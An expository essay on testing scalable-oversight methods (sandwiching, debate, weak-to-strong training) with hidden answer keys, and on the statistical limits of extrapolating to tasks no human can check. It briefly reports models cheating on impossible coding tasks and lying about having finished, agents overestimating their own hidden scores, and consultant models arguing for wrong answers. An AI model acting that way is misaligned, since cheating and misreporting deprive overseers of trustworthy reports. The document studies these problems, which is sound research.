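# Hidden ground truth as an experimental stand-in for tasks no human can check

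## Tasks no one can check, and why experimenters hide known answers

Developers steer today's AI systems largely by human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant, people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a case where it would stop working. A model more capable than any programmer writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and no reviewer can reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model's answers about it are honest.

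Researchers have several ideas for supervising AI on tasks no one can check, such as having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or training a model on work people can grade and trusting the skill to carry over. Testing whether these methods work requires comparing the answers they produce with the right answers, which nobody has for such tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over without some way to evaluate performance on the final task.

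To study tasks no one can check, researchers substitute tasks whose answers they know, hide the answers from whoever supervises the model, and use them only to score the result. How much these experiments reveal about tasks that really can't be checked depends on how similar supervising without seeing the answer is to supervising when no one knows it.

Ground truth is the set of correct answers that experimenters score against, such as the answer key for a collection of school mathematics problems. The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels, judgments or rewards, for instance a contractor who marks the better of two replies. A task is uncheckable when no available human can tell a right answer from a wrong one with the time and tools at hand, as with the million-line program. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the tasks on which researchers train or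 test a method and those on which people later use it. For example, a translator that learned from school-level sentences faces a distribution shift when it has to handle university texts.

A difficult task can still be easy to check. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that beats every human at Go and probably plays moves that top players could not recognize as good. Supervising it is still easy, because each game ends in a win or a loss, which gives an exact score. Some tasks without clear evaluation criteria, which Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy, are also easy to check. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy by that standard, since it is hard to write down what makes something a bus, but anyone can do it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human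 judgment is also systematically flawed. Systematic flaws are the concern because a model that learns from human approval ends up with the kinds of errors that human reviewers overlook.

### Five reasons a task can be uncheckable

In the simplest case, the judge lacks only information. Someone who has not read a novel cannot tell whether an explanation of why a character left home is careful or invented. Reading the book would fix the problem.

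A judge may lack the skill to check an answer, and acquiring that skill can take a long time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of deciding whether an injury counts as medical malpractice. A lay judge with the complete file may still not know the answer, because it can require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Irving and Askell add that some questions require so many kinds of expertise that no single person has them all.

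A task can also be impossible to check in the time available. A reviewer might easily follow any one page of the million-line program but be unable to finish the review before somebody needs to run it.

Other questions have an answer that nobody knows. Some can be settled by waiting, such as which shares will rise most over the next year, but for others waiting to find out is dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a very capable AI system would act against its developers' intentions in a situation where it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely put it in that situation to see. People can also find it hard to recognize that they don't know an answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travels. Physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of supporting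 evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists could have confidently supplied a wrong answer key on the subject.

Finally, a task may be impossible to check because there is no fact to know. Irving and Askell expect that people and cultures would still disagree about which actions are good or bad even if they knew everything and had unlimited time to think. They also describe questions whose right answer depends on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another, so there is no single correct share.

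Irving and Askell's list of reasons starts with bias, which does not fit under any of these five. A biased judge can have the material, the training and the time and still get the answer wrong. Bias also makes the other limits worse, because someone who knows they are missing something can decline to judge, while a biased judge tends to judge anyway.

When a judge lacks information, skill or time, an experimenter can get the ground truth from a better-placed judge. That isn't possible for the other two reasons, that nobody knows the answer or that no fact settles it.

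### Sandwiching

In a 2021 essay, Cotra proposed a design that directly uses the better placed judge. The essay began with the example of health advice from GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly have given people better advice than strangers on Reddit would. But it was trained to continue text, so a question about an illness tended to produce an imitation of a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had succeeded.

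Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and then looking for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one version, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, then people who cannot code try to get equally good results from it. In another, the experts are fluent in English and French, while the weaker group is fluent in only one and has at most a dictionary for the other. Cotra expected help to come partly from other models, which could explain technical terms or find and summarize papers, and partly from splitting a problem among many people or training them better.

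*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, turned the idea into a protocol and reported a first, simplified trial of it. The design has three parties. The non-experts understand what the task is and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires, but does not reliably apply it. The experts can do the task and judge it, but their only role is to evaluate the results.

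The non-experts go first, trying different ways of getting the model to perform the task until they are convinced that it does so reliably. They may use any technique, but no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. For medical advice, that rules out clinicians and medical literature. The experts examine the result only after the non-experts say they are satisfied, comparing the model with one the experts trained under their own careful supervision. Researchers then revise the technique and repeat the cycle. They should eventually be able to say whether any version of the technique works and, if none does, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

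The design is valuable because the experts stay out until the end. Until then, the non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model. They have a capable assistant they cannot trust and no straightforward way to be sure that any of their decisions is correct. If experts contributed earlier, a success would show only that expert supervision works, which nobody doubted. Bowman and colleagues ultimately want a technique that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, across many tasks, with no expert feedback.

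The model must also be capable of the task, because a model that isn't will fail under any supervisor, and experimenters would learn nothing about supervision from its failure. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task. A sandwiching experiment tries to close the gap between what the model can do and what it does when asked.

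Hiding known answers works only while somebody is better than the model. Cotra noted in an appendix that once a model picks shares better than every human analyst, there is no reference model backed by a ground-truth signal to compare it with. The essay assumes that methods that succeed in sandwiching experiments would probably keep working on models slightly more capable than the experts, provided that the experts' knowledge had not leaked into the tools and that the same tools had worked in several domains and for people of several ability levels. This is a reasonable bet for a model slightly better than the best humans, but it gets weaker as the gap grows, so Cotra listed further checks. One was to compare a model trained by assisted experts with a model trained by assisted laypeople, since with good enough assistance the two should behave alike. Another was to compare a share-picking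 model trained on human judgments with one trained on how the shares actually performed. Cotra did not want to rely on hindsight forever, because strongly superhuman systems might be able to interfere with the instruments people use to measure outcomes.

### Christiano's translation proposal

Sandwiching gives the weaker group a partial grasp of the whole task. A different proposal from the same year, Paul Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), divides the task into parts, only some of which the supervisors can judge. Christiano imagined a language model that has learned to predict text in both English and French, without any large collection of translations. People who know only English want to ask it, in English, about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and its answers about the literal meaning of words with a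 dictionary, but they have no good way to check its answers about tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad.

The experimenters train the model to answer accurately about grammar and literal meaning, and then ask it about tone. Bilingual speakers, who gave no help with tone during training, grade the answers. The model already uses tone to predict which words come next, so a bad answer would not mean that it lacked the information. The experiment tests whether training the model to report what it has learned about grammar and literal meaning also leads it to report what it has learned about tone. Christiano also noticed a problem with the scoring. Tone may simply be harder than grammar, so a difference in scores between the two is weak evidence about whether the training carried over. It is better to compare the scores of two models on the same category, one trained on that category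 and one not.

Christiano guessed that the plain version would fail, and proposed adding a weaker kind of supervision for the unchecked category. An English speaker cannot tell whether a claim about tone is true but can tell whether it is the right sort of claim. If the question is whether the author is angry or sad and the model replies by defining a French word, training can penalize the reply. Checks for consistency between answers would constrain the model further. A model that passed all these checks would either be telling the truth or bluffing well. Christiano hoped that, for a model already trained to be truthful about grammar and meaning, the easiest behavior to learn would be truthfulness throughout. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%. He made the proposal because he feared that later systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear.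 He did not expect that from models like GPT-3, so if they failed to generalize, the cause would be something more mundane that researchers could already study.

Christiano deliberately chose only three to five categories, although machine learning usually generalizes best from many varied examples. In the situation he cared about, the categories would run from questions people can answer quickly, to questions they can answer with careful thought, to questions where careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and finally to questions humans never answer correctly. There are only a few jumps between these categories, each to a new kind of question, and supervision on the earlier categories has to generalize to the last one without help.

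He had two doubts about the analogy. First, a model's training text already contains something close to honest answers to questions about French, but not convincing nonsense about French, so honesty might be artificially easy to get here and then fail on subjects that no human understands. A game like StarCraft would be a cleaner test if the training text contained nothing about it. Second, the line between grammar and tone may not resemble the line between what people can and cannot judge. This troubled him less, because he thought experiments could first establish what makes honesty carry over, and researchers could then ask whether the limit of human judgment is special in that respect. That order is sensible, but the second step still requires a judgment about tasks whose results nobody can check.

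### Three ways to hide an answer

Christiano's proposal and sandwiching both depend on supervisors who lack a skill. Experimenters can instead withhold information or time from a capable judge. For example, a model or a pair of debating models may read a text that the judge cannot see, or the judge may get only a few minutes with a story that takes half an hour to read. These setups directly reproduce a lack of information or time, since the same judge could do the task well with the text and enough time to read it.

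Another approach is to split the material by difficulty. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a setup in which a method may learn from labelled examples of a much easier task and unlabelled examples of the real one. The experimenters then score it on held-back labels, which would not exist for a task beyond human ability. This imitates supervisors with limited skill, who are reliable up to some level of difficulty and no use above it. Because the method gets no labels at all for the hard examples, the setup also loosely resembles questions that nobody can answer.

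The remaining option is to use a weaker supervisor, either a non-expert person, as in sandwiching, or a small model whose labels are used to train a larger one, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. This too imitates a lack of skill, but the supervisor labels everything, and the method has to work despite the errors in those labels.

Questions nobody can answer are harder to imitate, because the experimenter needs to know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved only after a model's training data ends, so that the problems were still open in everything the model has read. When no fact settles a question, an experiment can score only whether a method avoids a confident rating. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic word problems with liberal and conservative political claims, and looked for methods that would rate the correct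 solutions very high, the incorrect ones very low, and the political claims somewhere in between.

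## What must hold for a stand-in result to carry over

A stand-in experiment produces a score on tasks whose answers somebody knew. To conclude from that score that a method will also work on tasks nobody can check, researchers need an argument with three premises:

1. The method works on tasks whose answers the experimenters hid from the supervisor.
2. The step from tasks the supervisor could check to the hidden ones resembles the step from checkable to uncheckable tasks, in every respect that affects the method.
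3. The model behaves the same way on hidden-answer tasks as on uncheckable ones.

If all of these are true, the method works on uncheckable tasks. The experiment supports only the claim about hidden answers, because the claims about resemblance and behavior concern tasks that were not in it.

Every stand-in differs from the uncheckable task it represents, but most differences are harmless. Suppose a method has non-experts question a model until its wrong answers lead it into contradictions. Whether the questions are about medicine or tax law may not matter, but it matters a great deal whether wrong answers on the new tasks still lead to contradictions that a non-expert would notice. Labelled datasets leave out some features of real uncheckable tasks, and the method may depend on one of them.

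Models may also behave differently as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These tasks were impossible rather than uncheckable, and the testers could recognize the cheating because they knew the tasks had no solution. Still, a capable model can usually score well in a stand-in experiment by answering correctly, so the experiment may never trigger this behavior.

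Bowkis and colleagues analyze a similar argument about agents that train on an easier task in place of the one people care about. They worry most about whether success on the easier task indicates success on the real one. They worry less about whether performance in training carries over to use, because developers can keep training on new data after release. Continued training helps less with tasks no human can check, since somebody has to score the new data.

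### Uncheckable tasks are missing for a reason

Experimenters can score an item only if someone knows the answer, so stand-in experiments leave out tasks that no one can check. This can bias the results, because whatever makes a task uncheckable probably also affects how often a method gets it right. A long chain of reasoning with few places to test it is hard to judge and often hard to get right too. Sometimes a task that people can't check is easy for the method, such as adding a million numbers, which would take a person too long to check by hand but is trivial for a computer.

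Researchers who study court decisions have the same problem. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) consider whether an algorithm could predict better than a judge which defendants will fail to return to court. The records show an outcome only for defendants whom a judge released, since someone in jail cannot miss a court date. Judges had reasons for releasing them, so the released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

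D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the company's model was right to reject loans that officers had approved, but there were no such records for loans the model would have approved and officers had refused. The company hoped to use the model to lend more widely, so it couldn't test the decisions it most needed to check.

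Courts offer a partial solution to missing outcomes that uncheckable tasks do not. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who receives defendants at random and releases nearly all of them. The misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but New York City assigns judges almost at random and some release a large share of defendants, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from those judges. Their algorithm, which corrects for the missing outcomes in this way, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than a conventional model's.

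A researcher could try the same with checkers of increasing ability, plotting a method's accuracy against the share of tasks each checker can judge. But even the best checker can't judge the truly uncheckable tasks, so the plot would stop well short of them. Court records also have the advantage that the court finds out whether a released defendant comes back, whereas someone who acts on a model's answer to an uncheckable question may never find out whether it was right.

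Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this correction often fails on selective labels, even when the records contain every relevant fact. Reweighting needs at least a few labelled cases of each kind, and uncheckable tasks have none.

### How much the missing tasks could change the result

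Suppose a developer wants to use a supervision method on 1,000 tasks. Experts can check 700 of them, and the method is right on 90% of those, or 630. Nobody can check the other 300, and the method could get anywhere from none to all of them right. Without assumptions about those 300, its overall accuracy could be between 63% and 93%.

The economist Charles Manski worked out the general theory of such ranges. In his *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), the lower end is the accuracy on observed cases times their share of the total, here 0.9 × 0.7. The upper end adds the share of missing cases, here 0.3, so the range is always as wide as the missing share. Testing more tasks from the same source doesn't narrow it, because nobody could check about 30% of those either.

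Only an assumption about the missing tasks, or a way of checking some of them, makes the range smaller:

| Assumption about the 300 uncheckable tasks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% to 93% |
| The method gets at least half of them right | 78% to 93% |
| The method gets at least 80% of them right | 87% to 93% |
| The method does exactly as well as on the other 700 | 90% |

The range from 87% to 93% depends on the assumption that the method gets at least 80% of the uncheckable tasks right, which is the point in dispute. The experiment can't contradict any of these assumptions because it contains no scores for the 300 uncheckable tasks. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

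Social scientists often assume that missing cases are just like the observed ones. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments, and calls projecting results with untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation".

Scores on visible and hidden cases can differ widely even when every case has a known answer. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents long engineering tasks, with some example cases to work on and others hidden for scoring. On tasks where the agents knew their scores on the visible cases, they scored 20.4 points higher on those cases than on the hidden ones. The agents checked their own work often but overestimated their hidden scores by 18.5 points, apparently because their checks covered the same sort of case as the examples. If the method in the worked example lost 20 points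 on the uncheckable tasks, it would be right on 70% of them and on 84% overall, which is below the range that the 80% assumption allows. The benchmark measures something different, so it only illustrates how easily the assumption could fail.

Partial checks can shrink the missing share. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI system's performance on tasks beyond any single expert from "complementary" labels, which mark an option as wrong. Suppose each question has four options and an expert can rule out one wrong option, chosen at random. When the model answers wrongly, it will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if experts rule out 5% of the model's answers, the model is wrong about 15% of the time. Nobody needs to know the right answer, but the experts must between them be able to rule out the wrong options. If such labels covered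 200 of the 300 tasks, the range would narrow from 30 points to about 10, plus some sampling error.

### What unlabelled tasks can reveal

Researchers often have plenty of uncheckable tasks, just without answers. Machine learning has a theory of what those can contribute. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study classifiers that learn in a source domain with labels and then work in a target domain with few labels or none. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then serves a new user. They prove that, for any classifier in the class under study,

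target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

There is also a term for sampling error, which shrinks as researchers collect more unlabelled examples.

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong in the source domain, and researchers can estimate it from the source labels. The divergence is based on how often two classifiers in the class disagree with each other. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs, between their disagreement rate on source inputs and their disagreement rate on target inputs. Researchers can approximate it without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since the divergence is small if the two are hard to tell apart.

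The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any one classifier in the class achieves. If it is large, no classifier does well in both domains, and training on the source won't produce a good one for the target. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case for their purposes, which is reasonable for spam detection, where people mostly agree on what counts as spam. For uncheckable tasks, a small λ is one more assumption, because calculating λ requires target labels that don't exist.

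A small λ would not guarantee that a stand-in result carries over either. Imagine one classifier that marks an answer as good if it is correct, and another that marks it as good if a human reviewer would approve of it. The two always agree on checkable tasks but disagree on 40% of uncheckable ones. Since the first classifier is right everywhere, λ is zero. But the classifiers' disagreement rate is 40 points higher on the target than on the source, so half the divergence is at least 40 points, and the bound allows a target error of 40% or more. The bound should allow this much error because training on the checkable tasks could have produced either classifier. Without an answer key, someone with both classifiers could see that they disagree but would not know which one to believe.

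The bound is also hard to apply to large language models. It covers only yes-or-no classification, and if the class of classifiers is rich enough to separate the two sets of tasks perfectly, the divergence becomes so large that the bound allows any error rate. It is mainly useful here for showing which quantities researchers can measure and which they would have to assume.

### The extrapolator's circle

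In a 2008 book on extrapolation, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls a more general version of this problem the extrapolator's circle. For example, scientists test whether a chemical causes cancer in rats because they can't ethically test it on people. To trust the result, they need to know that rats resemble people in the ways that matter. But if finding that out requires knowing what the chemical does in people, the rat study is unnecessary.

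Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the circularity problem in extrapolation with a simple chain in which X causes Z and Z causes Y. If researchers show that both links exist in the target population, they already know that X causes Y there and do not need the experiment. Stand-in experiments face the same problem, because confirming that a method works the same way on uncheckable tasks seems to require knowing how often its answers to them are right.

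Steel replies that a partial comparison can be enough. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mold. It causes cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it get liver cancer more often, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer on its own. According to Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, which draws on Steel's book, researchers compared how each species processes the poison. The early stage was similar in all three, but at a later stage mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, and nobody had to run the whole experiment on people.

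Steel recommends comparing the model and the target at the late stages that any effect must pass through. If the cause still produces its usual change at such a stage, earlier differences haven't blocked it. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* uses the history of statins to reach a compatible conclusion, that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

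This reply has limits. Khosrowi notes that Steel's argument supports claims about whether a cause matters, and that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle at all. Khosrowi's own objection concerns predictions. The aflatoxin researchers had already seen both the exposure and the cancers in humans and wanted to know if one caused the other, but policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. If researchers find that free bed nets reduce malaria in one region, records from a region that has never had them can't show whether people there would hang them over beds or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the causal chain separately, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do.

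Researchers can apply a supervision method to uncheckable tasks today and watch its intermediate steps, but they can't see whether the final answers are right. Watching a step can still help explain why a method doesn't carry over, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. One method they found corrects those labels using the strong model's own preferences between pairs of answers, so it needs those preferences to be clear. When Wen and colleagues tried it in the company's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, within the noise. The strong model's preferences on the new data had been too faint to correct much.

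Measuring the strength of a model's preference doesn't require an answer key, so a developer could measure it on uncheckable tasks and expect little from the method where the preference is weak. A strong preference would be much less informative, since a model can strongly prefer a wrong answer. In this example, without ground truth, a partial comparison can predict that the method will fail but not that it will succeed.

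### Four conclusions of increasing strength

The conclusion that a method can fail requires less of a stand-in experiment than any other. One demonstration is enough, and it refutes any claim that the method works whenever answers are hidden. It also gives researchers a specific failure to look for elsewhere.

A stronger conclusion is that one method beats another. If method A is right on 90% of the 700 checkable tasks and method B on 80%, A is ahead by 70 tasks. To overtake A, B would have to get over 70 more of the 300 uncheckable tasks right than A does, for example by scoring 84% on them while A scored 60%. That is a large difference, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

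In lending, by contrast, researchers can sometimes compare two systems exactly despite the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a trial that randomly assigns whether officers decide each application with a model's help. Both groups of applicants contain about the same number who would repay, so if officers with help approve 50 more applicants who go on to repay, they must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer. Researchers can therefore make the comparison without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. Supervision methods have no such rule, because the number of checkable tasks a method gets right does not determine how many uncheckable ones it gets right.

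Methods can rank differently from one task to another, even when both tasks have answer keys. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the performance gap recovered by the two best methods its agents found. This score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. The agents developed the methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, where the best human-tuned method scored 0.23. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on coding, where the best human-tuned method still recovered about a quarter of the gap.

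Inferring the size of an effect is riskier still. The best method the agents found reached 0.97 on the chat data and 0.94 on mathematics, but only 0.47 on coding. It beat the human-tuned methods on all three, but its lead over the best of them fell from 0.74 on the chat data to about a third of that on coding. If an effect changes this much between chat and code, a figure from a stand-in experiment is a poor guide to its size on tasks that differ more.

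The strongest conclusion, that people can trust the method, requires a low rate of serious errors on the tasks nobody scored, often on the first attempt. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again, but that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The method in the worked example has no guarantee of a low rate of serious errors. It makes at least 70 errors in 1,000 tasks even if it gets every uncheckable one right, and it could make 370.

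### Do failures carry over better than successes?

A method that fails in a stand-in experiment seems likely to fail on uncheckable tasks too, since those are harder. When the standard is demanding, the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a developer requires 95% accuracy across 1,000 tasks, of which 700 are checkable. A method that is right on 90% of the checkable tasks can reach at most 93% overall, so the experiment proves that it falls short. Even a perfect score on the 700 couldn't prove that a method meets the standard, because it guarantees only 70% overall.

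If the standard is low, the experiment can also prove success. A method that gets 630 of the 700 checkable tasks right certainly gets more than half of the 1,000 right. But the experiment proves nothing about the 300 uncheckable tasks alone, since a method that failed on all 700 could in principle succeed on all 300.

Whether a failure carries over depends on its cause. Aflatoxin causes cancer in humans but not in mice, because mice can detoxify it in a way humans can't. A supervision method can likewise fail in an experiment because the model was too weak for the task, and then work with a stronger one. Wen and colleagues blame their own setup for the disappointing result on Sonnet 4. They asked the model only for a one-token choice between two answers, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out clearer preferences. If they are right, the failure came mostly from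 how they asked, and it would not carry over to an experiment that let the model reason first.

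## Hiding information or time from the judge

Researchers have hidden information from judges mainly to test debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two equally capable AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still see which side is right. Long stories are convenient for testing this because experimenters can show a story to the debaters but not the judge, a setup called information asymmetry.

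### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them old science-fiction stories. The question writers had read the whole text. One group of readers answered the questions with no time limit, and another group had only 45 seconds with the text. Experimenters keep questions that every unhurried reader got right and most hurried readers got wrong. They also cut the options to two, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.

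Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give the example of a story about an alien ship that is carrying people off. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. In both answer options, the concern is delivering the passengers unharmed, but one has them going to the ship's masters and the other to bounty hunters who are after them. Someone who hasn't read the story has little basis for choosing.

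A typical debate about such a question has four steps:

1. The experimenters assign one answer to each debater and give both debaters the story.
2. Each debater writes a short argument, usually with quotations. Software searches the story for each quotation and marks it as verified if the wording matches.
3. The debaters read each other's arguments and reply, often for three rounds in total.
4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer, which the experimenters compare with the answer key.

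In the alien ship debate, one side can quote the machine's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and add that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge can't confirm the second claim without reading the story, but the opponent has read it and would quote any passage that mentioned bounty hunters.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can teach a model only to sound right. Some experiments also test judges who get no help and judges who have read the story, to set a floor and a ceiling for the results.

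### Early results

The first debate experiments on QuALITY limited the judge's time instead of hiding the story completely. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and gave online workers 90 seconds to judge, with the story on screen. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On those questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw short excerpts picked by the writers, and 71.7% when they saw the arguments as well. The excerpts seemed to help, but adding the arguments did not. The follow-up experiment, which included the alien ship question, added counter-arguments and raised the limit to five minutes. Judges were right about 72% to 73% of the time with arguments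 and 75% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues then hid the story entirely and recruited people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge. A judge's score fell slightly with each extra round, because otherwise the judge could have kept going until the debaters had revealed the whole story. On average, the human debaters quoted only 3.5% of it. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were about equally accurate with the two methods, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with about 60% when a human consultant did.

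Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. In these debates, judges did much better than with a consultant:

| Experiment | No story, no help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
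|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human debaters | not tested | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 debaters | not tested | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: model judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4-Turbo debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% (QuALITY's own readers) |

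Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This result is encouraging for debate because training a model to win would also make it more persuasive.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports on models that practised debating against copies of themselves. Judges who heard a debate were right on 82.5% of easy questions and 65.7% of hard ones, nine points higher at both levels than judges who heard a single consultant (73.5% and 56.7%). Most of that lead disappeared when the judge heard two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other. Accuracy was then 82.2% on easy questions and 62.0% on hard ones, so hearing both sides mattered more than the back-and-forth.

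These debates may help mainly by giving the judge facts from the story. When Khan and colleagues let debaters use only quotations, model judges did better than when they saw both quotations and arguments. They did worst with arguments alone, since a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Most of the human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mainly on the quotations. A judge who is missing a passage needs someone to find it, but doesn't need much skill in weighing arguments.

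### What happens when nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The first used QuALITY, and the second used yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the right answer. In five other tasks, which covered school mathematics, formal logic, college subjects, common misconceptions, and GPQA without the explanation, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and could be at a disadvantage only in skill or knowledge. The ninth task combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

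Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, did the arguing. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy across the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than by simply answering the question alone:

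| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, because Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro has no skill gap when it judges its own copies. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, debate gave a small benefit or none when nothing was hidden, and it made no significant difference on the image task. Even on tasks where a text was normally hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it could read the text.

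The judge's mistakes help explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues looked at 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A debater can supply a missing passage by quoting it, but pointing out a flaw doesn't help a judge who can't follow the logic.

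When the text was hidden from the judge, the judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but there was little such pattern on tasks where nothing was hidden. The finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judgments may therefore not hold far beyond QuALITY.

Kenton and colleagues also tested models arguing for the answer they believed, as they probably would in training. A consultant was about equally likely to convince judges whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. None of the models had been trained to debate or to judge debates, so these results may understate what training could achieve.

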